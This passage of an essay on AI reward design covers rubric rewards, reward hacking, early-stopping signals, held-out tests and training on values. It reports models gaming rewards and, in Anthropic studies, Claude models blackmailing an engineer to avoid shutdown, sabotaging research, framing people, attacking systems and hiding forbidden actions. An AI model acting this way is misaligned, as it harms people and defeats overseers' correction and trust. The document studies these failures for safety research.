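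The training questions did not cause the problem. When the researchers trained the same model to imitate example answers from the same collection, without any reward, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage rose about as much as with the best reward. However, the model's score on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points.

A weighted sum doesn't always do damage, either. Appropriateness also fell by 11 points in science and 7 in general dialogue, but it rose by 16 in writing, and graders without a rubric overwhelmingly preferred the trained model's writing. The researchers can't fully explain the exception, but they suggest that in writing the model may work new material into the text instead of appending it.

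### Whether a list can be complete

Full supervision in Austin's sense requires a list of the critical qualities, not of every quality. For a mathematics problem with one correct answer, checking that answer may come close to full supervision. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes work that used such checks where they exist and rubrics for open-ended questions, which gave better results than either alone.

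An open-ended answer can go wrong in ways that nobody thought to list. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 percent. They suggest that the AI model writing the rubrics couldn't predict which mistakes would matter. Longer lists did help somewhat, since rubrics with only the essential criteria gave 34.9 percent.

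Developers can also search for gaps instead of predicting them. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses an adversarial process to find and repair faults in rubrics before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria and their weights during training, in response to the model's errors. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to keep updating the reward, and what Blau's managers did when they added seven indicators. Developers are in a better position than those managers because they can read any answer and change the reward the same day. But they can only repair faults that a person or an AI grader notices.

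*Rubric Dropout* instead leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step. This should make any single criterion harder to exploit, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

Theory doesn't settle whether complete coverage is possible. Wang and Huang assume as an axiom that an evaluation covers fewer qualities than matter, so their theorem can't be evidence for it. A grader who judges the answer as a whole may respond to qualities that nobody listed. That could be why a single score for the whole rubric beat the weighted sum in both Gunjal and colleagues' experiments and the later medical one. But with an overall score, developers no longer know exactly what they are rewarding.

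### Stopping earlier

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal lowers the commission when a measure leaves out important work. Developers can similarly stop training sooner or strengthen the KL penalty, which had much the same effect as stopping early in Gao and colleagues' experiments. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) observes that optimizing a reward model typically brings real improvement at first. If so, developers mainly need to know when to stop.

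The training score won't tell them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak grader, that score kept rising almost to the end, long after the HealthBench result had peaked. The researchers therefore looked for a warning sign in the model itself:

1. They showed the model the rubric and had it write answers.
2. They calculated how probable the model found those answers with the rubric in view.
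3. They calculated how probable it found the same answers without the rubric.

As the model learns to answer the way the rubric describes, the difference between the two shrinks. When the difference stops shrinking, the model has stopped learning what the rubric was meant to teach. In all four main training runs, this signal was best within 100 steps of the point where a panel of stronger graders scored the model highest.

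The signal can't detect damage to qualities outside the rubric, because the rubric is its only standard. With the strong grader, the signal kept improving until the end of training. A developer relying on it would have kept training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model's medical answers.

Stopping training early also helps little if most of the damage happens at the start. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tracked training on the weighted sum for 300 steps. Appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, more than 60 percent of the total loss, and reached 23.8 by the end. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to keep the model from learning much. Judged by the physicians' criteria, this is like the case in which the best commission in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is zero.

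Even when weak optimization prevents harm, it limits what the model can learn. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a KL penalty slows training, and that the developers of some recent models, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped it for tasks where simple rules can check the answer.

Ackermann and colleagues propose a different restraint, called *gradient regularization*. It lets the model move far from its starting point but discourages it from settling where a small change would alter the reward sharply. They reason that real quality rarely depends on trivial details, so a high score that depends on one peculiar layout is probably a mistake. In one experiment, a very small model practiced school mathematics with an AI grader. Its true accuracy collapsed just as the reward became very sensitive to small changes, and penalizing that sensitivity prevented the collapse. The researchers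 report better results than with a KL penalty in a range of experiments.

They acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover a reward that is wrong over a broad, smooth region. A reward that ignores correctness everywhere is wrong in this way, because no small change to the answer would reveal the problem. Gradient regularization therefore seems better suited to handling errors in scoring than the omissions that concerned Austin.

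### Tests kept out of training

Informational measurement is easier with AI systems in one respect, because a test can't shape the system unless somebody acts on the result. An interviewer, by contrast, may distort a figure because she suspects her manager will use it against her next year. But an AI system that recognizes a test may behave differently while taking it.

Researchers often keep a second measure for this purpose. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* used a stronger grader from a different model family to mark the same answers as the training grader. The stronger grader's marks never entered the reward. When the training grader's marks rose much further than the stronger grader's, the paper treated this as a sign of reward hacking.

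A test is useful only if its results influence decisions, but those decisions can gradually turn the test into a reward. Suppose developers train ten versions of a system and release the one that scores highest on a test. Even if no version was trained on the test, the developers chose the released one for its score.

Suppose a version's score is the sum of how well it really behaves and a knack for this particular test, and the two vary independently across versions, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of ten versions will score about 2.2 above the mean, and half of that will come from the knack. If the developers make ten variations of the winner and choose again, the knack grows again.

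Once the easy improvements are gone, a smaller share of each gain in test score is real. If real behavior varies only half as much between versions as it did before, while the knack for the test varies as much as ever, only a fifth of each further gain is real. Choosing versions by their scores still yields slightly better ones, but the scores become a steadily worse guide to how the system behaves elsewhere.

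Automated research can speed this up. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude repeatedly searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them out to improve other models on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, such as deception and privacy violations. Claude succeeded on all ten without making the models less capable. The improvements may well be genuine, but because Claude was optimizing for the benchmarks, evidence that the models behave better in general has to come from tests not used in the search.

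Developers can slow the process by consulting a test rarely, replacing it often, and using it to decide whether to release a system rather than to choose between versions. OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update had no such separation between test and reward.

### Training values

The nearest equivalent of delegation in AI is to train a system on the reasons for behaving well and hope it applies them in situations that no written criterion covers.

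*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to do this. In fictional test scenarios, older Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and included hardly any situations in which the model used tools and acted on its own. In those situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

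The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 directly on thousands of scenarios much like the tests. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
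| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% or less |

Adding the reasons made a far bigger difference than training on the good behavior alone. The most interesting result, in the last row, comes from training on advice, because the advice was much less like the tests. In those examples the user, not Claude, could get what they want by breaking a rule, and Claude helps them think it through. Training on the advice also did better than the direct training on a broader automated assessment.

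Direct training, by contrast, improved the test results without reducing misbehavior on audits the researchers had kept separate. Anthropic had used it for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. An office that coached its interviewers for one inspection would have the same problem.

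The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. None of the stories dealt with blackmail. Training on both the documents and the stories reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefit persisted through later reward training.

A more recent assessment from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is less hopeful. Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside AI models, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He points to incidents in which Claude and other models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models also do more of their reasoning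 without writing it down, so developers who read only the written reasoning may miss more.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carried over to unfamiliar tests and others did not, and they admit that they don't fully understand why. Their best results are probably somewhat inflated, because they compared many training datasets on the same tests. Some of their findings also fit Lindsey's description. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a different name, as if its good conduct belonged partly to the character called Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked what it believed itself.

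Training values doesn't avoid the problem of coverage either, because the values have to come from some signal. For the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to follow the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, misbehavior was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. The result depended on what the constitution said and how well Claude applied it, and any concern that both overlooked would also be missing from the training. In the direct training, the researchers also tried choosing examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for human feedback. This worked even worse than choosing examples in which the model declined to misbehave, apparently because the reward model evaluated such situations poorly.

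A principle can still cover more cases than a list. An assistant that has learned why it shouldn't deceive people may avoid a kind of deception that no rubric mentions, if the training generalizes. Austin saw the same advantage in an interviewer who cares about job seekers and so looks for vacancies without being given a target.

Rewarding such an interviewer for interviewing was safe only if her concern survived the reward. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether Claude's values survived further reward training, but they chose tasks that themselves discouraged harmful behavior. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. A harder test would be to train the values first and then reward something that conflicts with them.
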